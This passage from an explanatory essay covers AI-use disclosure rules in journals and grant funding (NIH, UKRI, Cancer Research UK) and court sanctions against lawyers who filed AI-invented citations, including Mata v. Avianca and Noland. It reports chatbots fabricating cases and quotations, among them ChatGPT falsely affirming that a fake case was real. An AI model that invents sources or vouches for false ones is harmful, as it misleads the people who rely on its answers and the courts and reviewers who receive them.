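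The gap does not show that nine authors in ten are hiding something, because the highest estimates count papers with any sign of AI, including signs left by the light editing that many journals exempt. Detection tools also produce false positives. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review of orthopaedic journals' policies, lists false positives and inconsistent guidelines as possible causes of Sweeney's result. But for these causes to explain the whole gap, nearly everyone would have to use AI only in exempt ways. Perlis, who ran the JAMA study, called AI use "absolutely underreported".

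Authors also have reasons not to declare AI use. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that journals do not say how they weigh a declaration, so an author may fear that editors will mark down a polished paper that admits to AI help. Matsubara adds that many journals require a declaration when AI is used to "revise" or "edit" but not to check grammar, a distinction that is hard to draw in practice. The JAMA figures may add to authors' fear, because manuscripts that editors rejected before review, or that authors withdrew, were more likely to carry a declaration than those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. This does not show that editors penalized disclosure, because weaker papers may simply involve more AI use.

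Some journals have responded by asking every author about AI. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, announced that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require a statement about AI in every paper, and promised "no 'penalty' for using AI". JMIR (2023), which publishes journals on digital health, has asked authors a dedicated question about AI at submission since October 2026. A direct question makes it harder to stay silent, since an author who wants to hide AI use has to give a false answer. But it is unlikely to close the gap between use and disclosure, because the BMJ journals made their questions about AI mandatory in April 2024 and still had a disclosure rate of only 5.7%.

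An honest declaration of AI use can still fail to give editors the information they need. Editors at health professions education journals, interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, mostly expected authors to name the tool, state the task and accept responsibility, but said authors often left out these basics or put them in the wrong place.

*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes a failed disclosure rule at SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. Authors had to disclose their AI use, but the rule was so vague that Kretschmer, who served on the programme committee, judged it "effectively useless". SODA received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers Kretschmer had to review, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. One group admitted that they had never read their own submission. They wanted to see whether a fully generated paper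 could get past human referees, and they planned to train their model on the referees' comments.

Kretschmer's remedy is mandatory, detailed disclosure. The essay opens with an example, a list of the jobs GPT-5.6 Sol did, from checking facts to recalling forgotten words. Referees can use this kind of detail to decide where to look harder. But it would not have stopped the authors who never read their paper, because they could have described their method in full and still wasted the referees' time. The relevant rule for them is one that holds authors responsible for their paper and penalizes them for submitting work that nobody has checked.

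### When non-disclosure is misconduct

An author who breaks a journal's disclosure rule can lose the paper. A finding of research misconduct is more serious, because it can end grants and careers. In the United States, misconduct generally means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. NIH (2026), in reminders to researchers written with the federal Office of Research Integrity, explains when AI use may count as misconduct. The researcher must have departed from accepted practice intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. An honest mistake is not misconduct, but a researcher who never looked at what a model produced might well count as reckless.

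The agency says that generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way could be fabrication or falsification, that altering an image with AI without full disclosure may be falsification, and that presenting nonexistent references as real could be fabrication. In these cases the researcher has made a false statement about evidence, and the AI is only the means. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research in most fields outside medicine, takes the same view, and its definition of misconduct covers acts committed through AI tools.

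The agency's example of plagiarism, copying substantial portions of text with AI tools without disclosing it, is less clear. If the model reproduces another researcher's paragraphs, this is ordinary plagiarism, but if it writes new sentences, no one's words were stolen and the fault is closer to concealment. The agency does not plan to raise concerns about AI use that follows responsible practice, and undeclared polishing of a researcher's own prose is not on its list. The publisher Frontiers argues in *AI in research* (2026) that the research world should stop treating every AI-related issue as misconduct.

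### The NIH's rule on original ideas

Since the deadline of 25 September 2025, the NIH has refused to consider any application that AI has "substantially developed" in whole or in any section, even if it contains no false statements. The full notice, NIH (2025), allows applicants to use AI for "limited aspects or in specific circumstances" but defines neither. NIH's *Apply Responsibly*, a short guide to the policy, describes the permitted use as a way to reduce administrative burden. The agency's 2026 reminders also permit using AI to edit and polish text, if the policies that apply to the researcher allow it.

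An applicant with an entirely original hypothesis might have AI write the routine plan for storing the project's data. This looks like the kind of administrative work the agency is happy to see reduced. But the plan might also count as a section that AI substantially developed, and one such section is enough to disqualify the application.

If the agency detects the AI only after making an award, it can refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity and, at the same time, disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant. Universities have passed the risk on to individuals. At UCSF, a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) must certify that the ideas in the application are their own and that AI did not substantially develop the application or any section of it.

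The notice also limits each investigator to six applications a year, whether or not they use AI to write them. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. The agency said it set the limit because AI had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round.

### What other funders ask

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most of the British government's research money, is much more relaxed about AI contributing ideas. Its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lists helping to generate ideas or develop hypotheses as an example of a substantive use that applicants could declare. UKRI expects applicants to be open about such uses, but promises that the information will not affect the assessment and forbids assessors to speculate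 about whether an applicant used AI. Applicants do not need to declare minimal uses, which include translating an application into English, improving its English and shortening it.

UKRI does set an upper limit, in that applicants must not use AI to generate an application, or a section of one, "without human involvement". This is far easier to satisfy than the NIH's test, which depends on how much the AI contributed. UKRI requires only that a person contributed something, so an applicant who writes a prompt and edits the answer presumably complies. UKRI can reject applications, bar researchers from applying for any period and reclaim unspent money, but only after an investigation has upheld an allegation of misconduct at least in part.

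Cancer Research UK's *Use of generative AI in funding applications* requires applicants to attribute AI output explicitly and, where practicable, to name the model and explain how they generated the content, for example by giving the prompt. A university that approves an application must also take responsibility for ensuring that its content does not breach the charity's integrity guidelines. In the United States, the NSF says that investigators are responsible for accuracy and originality, and encourages them to disclose AI use.

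Suppose a biologist asks a model for ten hypotheses about why a tumour resists a drug, picks the fourth, and spends a month turning it into an application without further AI help. The biologist would declare the use of AI in an application to UKRI, and would also name the model in one to Cancer Research UK. At the NIH, the result depends on whether an official follows the rule's wording or its purpose. The biologist developed the application, so AI did not "substantially develop" it. But the idea came from the model, and the agency says it wants the applicant's original ideas. At UCSF, the biologist would have to decide whether to sign.

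### If the idea is good, why does its source matter?

A responsibility rule would already make applicants answer for any idea they submit, so the NIH must have another reason to exclude ideas that come from AI. It mentions originality, fairness and the strain on reviewers.

NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the agency had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 round, with small-business applications still to come. The previous record was 33,640, set in the May 2026 round. To cope, review panels will discuss only 30 to 35% of applications at most meetings, instead of the usual half or so. The agency first adopted such measures after a lapse in government funding in late 2025 made it miss many review meetings, but it now gives the number of applications as the reason for keeping them.

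The cap of six applications evidently did not stop the growth. It was unlikely to, since *Apply Responsibly* points out that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, and the cap does not affect applicants who go from one application to two. The agency does not say how much of the increase is due to AI, and researchers may also apply more often when money is tight. The originality rule is even less suited to reducing the workload, because somebody has to examine an application to decide whether AI developed it.

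Fairness to other applicants is a good reason for the cap. An investigator who submits 40 applications gets 40 chances at an award and takes reviewers' time from people who submit one. But the unfairness comes from the number of applications, and would be the same if a large human staff had written them. Banning AI help can also make a competition less fair. UKRI says AI can lower language barriers and support neurodivergent applicants. People who write in a second language seem to rely on AI more, or at least to admit it more often. In the JAMA study and in *Lexical Diffusion*, authors based in countries where English is not the main or official language were more likely to declare AI use.

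An idea can be original because nobody has had it before or because it is the applicant's own. If language models produced no new ideas, a funder that wanted them would have a practical reason to exclude the models.

### What AI use does to grant applications

The best evidence on this comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which studied applications to the NIH and the NSF. Two large American research universities gave the team the abstracts of every proposal their researchers had submitted with requested start dates from 2021 to 2025, including those that failed. These covered about 4,100 NIH proposals and 1,600 NSF proposals. The team also collected the public abstracts of about 74,000 NIH and 57,000 NSF awards from the same years.

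Researchers estimated AI use by having a GPT-3.5 model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common. They compared word frequencies in the original and rewritten versions, then used the differences to estimate the share of sentences in later abstracts that AI had modified. The estimated share was stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another centred on about 10 to 15% of sentences modified.

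The researchers then measured how distinctive each proposal was. They converted the abstracts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated how far each one was from everything the same agency had funded the previous year. They ranked the proposals by this distance and compared each investigator's proposals with one another, so that differences in talent or taste between people would not distort the result.

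When investigators used more AI, their proposals were closer to what the agency had just funded. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points among NSF awards and about four among NIH awards. The wording alone does not seem to explain this, because distinctiveness hardly changed when the researchers had AI rewrite the 2021 abstracts without changing the science.

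The same increase in AI use was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in the chance of NIH funding, but had no significant link to NSF funding. NIH grants with more AI use also led to about 5% more publications in the first year or two, but to no significant increase in highly cited papers.

These results give some support to the worry about stale ideas, but they do not justify the NIH's rule. Qian and colleagues stress that they found correlations, and investigators may turn to AI more for proposals that were already safe and routine. The estimates also cover only abstracts, and the private data come from only two universities. More importantly, an abstract in which AI has modified an eighth of the sentences probably contains the kind of limited help that the NIH allows, so the study is better evidence about permitted use than about applications that AI has largely developed.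 The method also could not detect that a model had suggested the central hypothesis over a week of conversation if the applicant then wrote the abstract alone.

The funding result is also awkward for the agency because its own reviewers, judging the proposals on their merits, tended to prefer those with more AI involvement. Almost all of these applications must have predated the rule, since they asked for start dates no later than 2025. Either the AI-assisted proposals were slightly better, or the reviewers were rewarding polish and familiarity. In the second case, the agency could do more for original research by changing what its reviewers reward.

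The argument from novelty is stronger when it concerns all the projects a funder supports, because it then doesn't depend on any single idea being bad. A funder spreads its money over many projects because it cannot tell which will succeed. If thousands of applicants consult the same few models, each may get a sensible idea, but the ideas will tend to resemble each other, and the funder will end up with a narrower range of projects. Reviewers would not notice, since each application looks good by itself. The drop in distinctiveness is what we would expect if this were happening. This gives funders a reason to care where ideas come from, although they could also respond by setting money aside for unusual proposals, whoever or whatever thought of them.

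### What the application says about the applicant

The other sense of originality, that the idea is the applicant's own, matters because a grant application is partly a test of the person. Readers can judge a published paper by its results without knowing much about its authors. An application contains only plans, so the funder has to guess whether the applicant will notice when an experiment goes wrong and think of something better. A well-argued proposal is evidence of that ability, unless a model wrote the argument.

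This is the most convincing reason for keeping ideas human, but it has two weaknesses. First, the scientist will have the same AI tools after winning the grant, so the funder needs to know how well the scientist works with them. Getting a good hypothesis out of a model and recognising it as good is a useful skill. Second, the funder can interview the applicant. UKRI does so for some of its schemes and forbids applicants to use generative AI during the interview. An applicant who understands the project will be able to defend it there, whoever first suggested it. But interviewing everyone would be far too expensive for an agency with 35,000 applications in a round, so the NIH has to infer a good deal from the written application.

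In *AI, libraries, and literacy*, an editorial in the *Journal of the Medical Library Association*, Kraft (2026) argues that handing too much mental work to AI threatens the deep thinking on which learning depends, and that research must remain centred on humans. The risk is greatest for students and early-career scientists, who learn to have ideas partly by having bad ones. Kraft offers authors a framework, built on compliance, verifiability and disclosure, for deciding whether and when to use AI, rather than calling for a ban.

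### Opinions

The argument from the person is stronger for opinion pieces. When an experienced surgeon writes that a new operation is not worth its risks, readers give the view weight because of the operations the surgeon has done. A model could produce the same words, and perhaps better arguments, but the words would not be evidence of what an experienced surgeon thinks.

This does not mean that the surgeon has to do the drafting. Voters hold politicians to what they say in speeches that others wrote. The future ACM conference co-chair who had AI write a blog post from a detailed prompt says the post entirely reflects the blogger's own opinion, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. The JAMA Network would not accept such a post as an opinion piece, so its rule excludes some people who hold the opinion they sign, as well as its intended targets, who have no opinion until the model supplies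 one.

The editors could defend this as an acceptable drawback of a rule that is simple to state. Writing a letter used to take an evening, which discouraged people who had nothing to say, and a ban on AI drafting is meant to restore that effort. But it works only on people who obey it. In the JAMA study, opinion pieces and letters were more likely than original research to come with a declaration of AI use, with odds about 1.7 to 1.8 times as high. Under the new rule, authors who declared their AI use have to stop using it or stop admitting it, while those who used it without declaring it can carry on as before. Requiring a short account of the author's experience with the topic would deal more directly with letters from people who lack that experience.

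### Relying on the signer's word

Rules about where ideas and opinions come from are hard to enforce because nobody can tell from the finished document who thought of them. An editor can look up a reference without trusting the author, but a funder checking the origin of a hypothesis would need to see the applicant's chat history or have the applicant admit using AI for it.

The NIH says it will use the latest technology to detect AI-generated content. Such tools examine wording, but the rule is about ideas, so they may miss a model's proposal that an applicant has rewritten by hand and flag an entirely original proposal that a model has polished.

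Wording is also a shifting signal of AI use. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 abstracts of funded NSF, NIH and UKRI grants, dating from late 2017 to mid-2026, for 68 words and phrases that language models overuse. After ChatGPT's release, the rate of these terms rose by 52% at the NSF, 27% at the NIH and 54% at UKRI. In the most recent quarters it fell well below its peak at the NSF and UKRI but kept climbing at the NIH, the funder with the strictest rule.

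Many of those grants probably began as applications written before the NIH's rule took effect, so they do not show that the rule failed. The falls elsewhere do not show that researchers have stopped using AI either, since newer models may use fewer of the telltale words, and writers who have heard about the words may delete them. Naser concludes that the rate is not a stable measure, and that any policy relying on it as evidence has to take that into account.

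For now, the NIH's rule depends mostly on the certificate that investigators sign. An investigator who signs UCSF's form makes a factual claim about how the application came about, and the NIH can rarely disprove it. If leaked messages or a colleague's account ever do, the NIH will have a false signed statement and will not need to show that the idea was bad or that the project failed.

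## A lawyer's signature: what courts punish after fabricated citations

A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for cases that anyone with a legal database can look up in minutes, whereas a grant applicant's certification of where an idea came from is harder to check. Judges have checked many briefs since 2023, and they have explained in detail in published orders what they expect of a person who signs work produced with AI's help.

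### What the signature certifies

In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, requires at least one lawyer in the case to sign every motion or other paper in their own name. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. Anyone who signs a paper, files it or later argues from it certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment, and that its factual claims and denials have a basis in evidence. They also certify that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law, and citing an invented case violates that certification.

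Signers certify a filing only to the best of their knowledge after an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so a lawyer who checked properly and was still wrong has not broken the rule. An honest belief is not enough, though, because courts ask what a reasonable person would have done. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the US Supreme Court applied this standard even to a client who had signed. The client, a publisher, had planted deliberate errors in its directories and accused a rival of copying them. After an hour on the telephone, a judge's clerk found that nearly all the supposed errors were accurate entries.

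The duty is also personal. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned a fine on a law firm for a paper that one partner had signed, because the rule was meant to impress on the signer a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". A 1993 amendment made firms jointly responsible in ordinary cases but did not change the signer's own duty.

Signers need not do everything themselves. The committee that tightened the rule in 1983 listed dependence on another lawyer among the circumstances that bear on whether an inquiry was reasonable. A partner whose associate has read the cases can point to that inquiry, and the associate has a licence to lose, whereas a partner who relies on a language model's draft has no inquiry to point to. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign without thinking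 about what the act means. Chatbots have made this long-standing bad habit more likely to lead to sanctions.

### The first cases

The first widely reported case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in Manhattan decided in June 2023. A lawyer for a passenger suing the airline over an injury asked ChatGPT for precedents. He was not admitted to the federal court, so a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was fabricated but listed a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, on its panel, as Elrod recalled in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes.

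Judge Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements to the court. He imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm, and made them write to their client and to the judges named on the invented opinions, according to *Oregon AI Sanction*, a survey of such orders by the legal-data company Vaquill AI. He found that a brief relying on a fake opinion already broke Rule 11, because "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Other courts have quoted that line many times since.

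The American Bar Association, whose model rules are the basis for most states' professional conduct rules, took the same approach in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion applies the existing duties of competence, honesty towards the court and supervision to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's benefits and risks or get help from someone who does, and managers must set clear policies on its use. According to Vaquill AI, how much checking the opinion requires depends on the tool and the task. For citations, however, courts have not accepted anything less than reading the source.

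### *Noland v. Land of the Free*, step by step

The California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025) is worth examining closely because the judges believed nearly everything the lawyer told them. A leasing agent had sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over unpaid wages and commissions, and her lawyer appealed after she lost. Because this was a state case, the court applied California's counterparts to Rule 11 and its own rules on briefs.

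The opening brief contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, and 21 of them were invented. The reply brief contained many more. Most of the cases were real, which made the errors harder to see, but a few did not exist. The brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* at length on repeated motions for summary judgment, a way of deciding a claim without a trial, but the real opinion never mentions summary judgment.

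The court ordered the lawyer to explain why it should not sanction him. He said he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and run the result through other AI systems to look for errors. He filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions. He had not known that AI tools invent sources. He accepted responsibility but asked to correct the briefs instead of paying a sanction, on the grounds that most of the citations were accurate and the arguments were sound.

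The judges accepted his statement that he had not meant to deceive, but they rejected each of his points. The press had covered invented citations since 2023, and the State Bar had published guidance on them that November, so a lawyer using these tools should have known. The errors ran through both briefs. If real cases supported his arguments, it was his job to find them, not the court's. The judges refused to accept revised briefs.

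Using other AI tools as a check did not help him either. Mixon concludes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that "AI cannot verify AI". That is slightly too strong, since a program that compared each quotation with the text of the cited case would have caught most of the fabrications. But the court requires the responsible lawyer to have "personally read and verified" every citation in a filing, whatever its source and however good the tool.

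The lawyer had to pay $10,000 to the court, which had spent time trying to trace the fabricated authorities. An earlier California court had found that penalties for frivolous appeals generally ranged from $6,000 to $12,500, and the judges noted that costs had risen since. They kept the amount "conservative" because he was remorseful and had not acted on purpose. He also had to give his client a copy of the opinion, and the clerk had to send one to the State Bar. The judges could have dismissed the appeal, but they saw no sign that the client had known about the fabrications, so they considered her arguments and rejected them on their merits.

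Her opponents had asked for all their legal fees, but the judges awarded them only the ordinary costs of the appeal. One reason was that the opponents had not told the court about the invented quotations, and seemed to have noticed them only when the court issued its order. The other was that they had not filed a statement of their fees.

### What raises or lowers a penalty

Two late-2025 cases in the federal court in Oregon show the range of judges' responses. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a firm that had filed two fake citations generated by AI promptly admitted it and voluntarily took remedial steps. The judge was satisfied and did not sanction the firm, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

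The other case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery, cost two lawyers $110,204.38. Across three briefs, the plaintiffs' side cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight invented quotations. Vaquill AI's timeline explains much of the penalty. The defendants pointed out two invented cases on 4 April 2025 and suggested that AI might be the cause. On 2 May the plaintiffs filed another brief with six more invented cases. Later that month they filed amended briefs that deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supported. In one place they only removed the quotation marks from an invented quotation.

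Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up. He fined the lead lawyer $15,500 and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently. In March 2026 he set the defendants' legal fees at $94,704.38, of which the lead lawyer owed 85% and a local lawyer the rest. He dismissed the claims partly because of evidence that one plaintiff, who had often represented herself in court, had probably produced the fake material with an AI tool, and partly because neither she nor her lawyer had explained what happened. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes Clarke as writing that their silence "speaks volumes".

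Clarke based the fine on *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Lagesen, 2025), which the state's Court of Appeals had decided a few days earlier. That decision set fines of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. Clarke worried that a lawyer who knows the fine for a fake case could decide that the time saved is worth it, though adding the opponents' fees makes the total unpredictable. In March 2026 the state court applied the same formula to a brief with at least 15 invented citations and nine invented quotations. The minimum came to $16,500, but the court fined the lawyer $10,000 because he had explained himself in detail and changed his office's procedures.

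The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, decided two cases three weeks apart that differed mainly in how the lawyers behaved once caught. In the first, *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), the judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in three connected appeals over a town fireworks show. They ordered the two lawyers to say who had written the briefs, whether AI had helped and how they had checked the citations. The lawyers refused, saying the order was void and the court was harassing them. The judges fined them $15,000 each and made them pay all the other side's fees and double its costs.

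Bush listed four things that made the case worse: the lawyers were already appealing against sanctions, courts had previously disciplined both of them for dishonesty, they had defied a direct order, and their replies were contemptuous. He also justified the size of the fines by saying that smaller ones had "plainly been inadequate" to stop the flow of similar cases.

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer was representing, at public expense, a defendant who could not afford one. The judges became suspicious when they saw that his brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", after an AI product from the legal publisher Westlaw. The brief attributed three invented quotations to real legal sources and misdescribed two cases. Although the lawyer admitted everything at once and had not been disciplined in 40 years of practice, the judges took him off the case, refused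 to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. They did not fine him.

The lawyer in *Fletcher* attributed 16 fabricated quotations and five other misstatements to "publicly available versions of the cases", and mentioned AI only when the judges asked directly. They fined her $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more candid. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case, one lawyer described two invented cases as typing errors, and another told the judges at the hearing that AI "was not used". The judges fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from the court for six months, according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. The lawyers' opening brief had fewer fabrications than the brief in *Fletcher*, so the number of errors evidently matters less than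 how the lawyer responds to them, though courts also differ widely in how they treat similar conduct.

The courts' emphasis on candour makes sense if accountability means having to explain oneself to a forum, as Bovens defines it. A lawyer who misleads the judges about the source of an error has failed a second time to answer for the brief. Candour also has a practical purpose, because only the lawyer knows whether the same method produced the firm's other briefs. In *LNU*, the judges found invented cases in two more of the firm's pending appeals.

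English courts use different penalties for the same conduct. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a junior barrister had cited five cases that did not exist, and a judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's AI-assisted legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. It held that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, which can end in prison, but chose not to start them, partly because she was so junior. It warned that this choice should not be treated as a precedent.

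### Who else has to answer

Rule 11 applies to everyone who signs a filing. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kansas sanctioned several lawyers on one side of a patent case against the retailer Overstock for signing filings with fabricated authority. Judges usually fine co-signers less than the person who caused the problem. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), the lawyer who drafted the motion paid $3,000 and lost permission to appear in the case, while two other signers paid $1,000 each. In the Pennsylvania trademark case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania did not fine the local lawyer.

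The local lawyer in *Couvrette* had not signed the faulty briefs. He had signed only the papers that let the lead lawyer, who was from California, appear in Oregon, and he said he did not know he was supposed to review anything. But the court's local rules require a lawyer in that position to "meaningfully participate" in the case, and he had told the court he understood them. In the order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026), Clarke accepted that a local lawyer does not ordinarily have to confirm the lead lawyer's citations. This one had to pay $14,205.66 because he did nothing, even after the judge had asked him to help keep the lead lawyer within the rules and he had developed serious concerns of his own.

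Courts give supervisors little credit for trusting their staff. The immigration firm in *LNU* had unlicensed law graduates write its legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. In *Farris*, the lawyer had asked a member of staff to run the AI tool, and the judges held that he fell short of his duty by leaving its supervision to staff. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, the lawyer told the judge that she had relied on an experienced writer and a supervising attorney, but the judge still withdrew her permission to appear in the case.

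Several of these firms had banned AI. The lawyers in *LNU* said they never suspected its use because their firm prohibited it. In the Oregon appeal that ended in a $10,000 penalty, the lawyer's office did not allow AI for drafting or research, but used it for an outline. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* describes how staff found few supporting cases in the legal databases, then searched the web and copied citations from what looked like genuine legal analysis. According to an order that ComplexDiscovery discusses, another firm told the court that it banned AI and trained staff on the ban every year, but it did not attach the policy. A ban can make things worse if it persuades the signer that there is no AI-written text to look for. It also cannot keep such text from turning up in web searches.

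Firms themselves have paid in some cases. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge acting for the court ordered two firms to pay $31,100 and did not penalize individual lawyers. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* sanctioned individual lawyers but not their firm. In *Ayinde*, the English High Court said that in future cases it would ask whether the leaders of a firm or barristers' chambers had met their own responsibilities.

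Rule 11 bars courts from fining a client for a lawyer's bad legal argument, and in *Whiting* the judges did not punish the client because they had no evidence that he took part. Clients can still be harmed, as in *Farris*, where the defendant had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs before the court would consider his sentence.

Lawyers do not have to answer for the other side's fabrications, though missing them can cost money. In a 2025 post, a University of Wisconsin–Madison librarian asks what *Noland* means for lawyers who fail to detect an opponent's fake citations. The judges in that case did not say that the other side had a duty to detect them. But the opponents in *Couvrette* flagged the fakes and received nearly $95,000, and those in *Whiting*, who used a footnote in their brief to raise doubts about the citations, received their full fees. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*,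 a fee dispute in Mississippi, both sides filed AI-invented citations, and the judge removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

People without a lawyer sign under the same rule. A federal judge in Mississippi ordered a man who was suing Amazon without a lawyer to pay the costs his invented citations had caused the company. The duty is harder for such litigants to meet, because they may not know how to look up a case or recognise what it decided. But free databases make it easy to check whether a case exists, so it seems fair to expect at least that. Judges also have fewer ways to penalise these litigants, who have no law licence or professional reputation to lose, and dismissing the claim may be the only penalty they would notice.

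### The courts protect checking, not drafting

None of these courts punished anyone for using AI to write a brief. The judges in *LNU* said the violation occurs when a lawyer signs and files the brief, not during research and drafting. They would treat an invented case the same way if it came from the lawyer's own "natural intelligence". The committee behind the Ninth Circuit's rules noted in December 2025 that the rules do not directly regulate how anyone produces a filing, whether alone, with a subordinate's help or with AI.

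Courts therefore hold whoever signs a filing responsible for it, regardless of who or what wrote it. They already had this rule because lawyers have always signed work by clerks and junior colleagues. Courts do worry about ghostwriting, and in *Whiting*, Bush explained that this is because the true author may escape liability. An AI can never be held liable, so someone else must accept full liability for what it writes.

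Courts require lawyers to confirm that a cited case exists, that it contains the quoted words, and that it supports the point. A database search settles the first two, but the third can take real legal work. The Ninth Circuit thinks errors of the third kind may prove more dangerous to the profession than invented cases, because judges and lawyers are less likely to notice them. The brief in *Farris* cited a case as having overturned a longer sentence when the judges had upheld it, an error that only someone who read the case would catch.

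The courts make allowances for ordinary carelessness. Bush's list of fake citations excluded typing errors and sloppy references. A lawyer who reads everything and still misunderstands a case is in a different position from one who read nothing, but a judge cannot always tell which happened. If the case is invented, the judge can be sure the lawyer didn't read it. ArXiv's ban relies on the same inference.

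### Counting the cases

The usual source for case counts is a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. In February 2026 it held 239 cases in which US lawyers were responsible, according to Elrod. That figure excludes the many such filings by people without lawyers, errors in judges' own rulings, and cases outside the US.

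Charlotin's database depends partly on people who send cases in, so well-publicised courts and countries probably appear more often than others. A case gets in only if a judge noticed the problem and wrote about it, so cases settled with a private warning are missing. In *LNU* the government's lawyers had not mentioned the invented cases in their own brief, and the cases might have gone unnoticed if one of the lawyers responsible had not found them while preparing for the hearing. But judges now look for invented citations in a way they did not in 2023, so the count would have risen somewhat even if lawyers had not changed their behaviour.

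### Do sanctions deter?

Whether sanctions deter is a legal question under Rule 11 as well as a practical one, because since 1993 the rule has limited a sanction to what is enough to deter the signer and others like them. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, took up the question in the early 1990s, when a special issue of its journal *FJC Directions* on Rule 11 included a section on whether sanctions "achieve the desired effect".

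Judge Elrod wrote that the problem of fabricated citations was "getting worse—not better" despite years of news stories, training and warnings. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* says that such filings have been increasing there. Some people continue even after a judge catches them. In one Oregon case, the plaintiffs had to resubmit papers that contained invented cases, and in less than 12 hours they filed a declaration with at least four more, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

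Rising numbers do not prove that sanctions fail, though, since the count might have been much higher without them. Far more lawyers use AI than in 2023, and their use may well have grown faster than the number of sanctions. Nobody has measured the relevant figure, which is the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented citations.

There is still good reason to doubt that larger fines will do much, because a penalty deters only people who know they are taking a risk. Several of these lawyers said they did not know. The lawyer in *Noland* had not heard that chatbots invent sources, the one in *Farris* was unfamiliar with his AI tool, and the signers in *LNU* believed their staff were not using AI. Such excuses are convenient, but the judges in *Noland* accepted one of them. For these lawyers, publicity probably matters more than the size of the fine, and the California judges said they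 published *Noland* as a warning.

For the rest, the chance of getting caught is likely to matter more than the size of the fine. With around 1.3 million lawyers in the United States and only 239 cases in less than three years, a lawyer who skips the checks may reasonably expect not to be caught. A fine also has to be paid to have any effect. By June 2026 the lead lawyer in *Couvrette* had not paid his $15,500, and Clarke ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt. The lawyer later told the court that he had never used AI.

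Courts could cheaply detect more fabricated citations by checking every citation against a database at filing. This would catch almost all invented cases before a judge or an opponent spent time on them. It would be less effective at catching real cases that a brief misdescribes, and it might encourage lawyers to treat a clean result as proof that they had done enough.

Licensing bodies can also suspend lawyers. According to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*, California's State Bar Court gave a lawyer a one-year suspension, of which she must serve 30 days, over a single filing, and counted her lack of candour against her. Losing a month of practice, with the reason on public record, is probably worse for most lawyers than a $2,500 fine.

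Sanctions also make the people responsible cover the costs they caused, which is fair even if it doesn't deter other lawyers. In *Whiting*, the judges and their staff had to verify every citation in the briefs, and the other side had to pay lawyers to answer them.

### Whether filers should declare AI use

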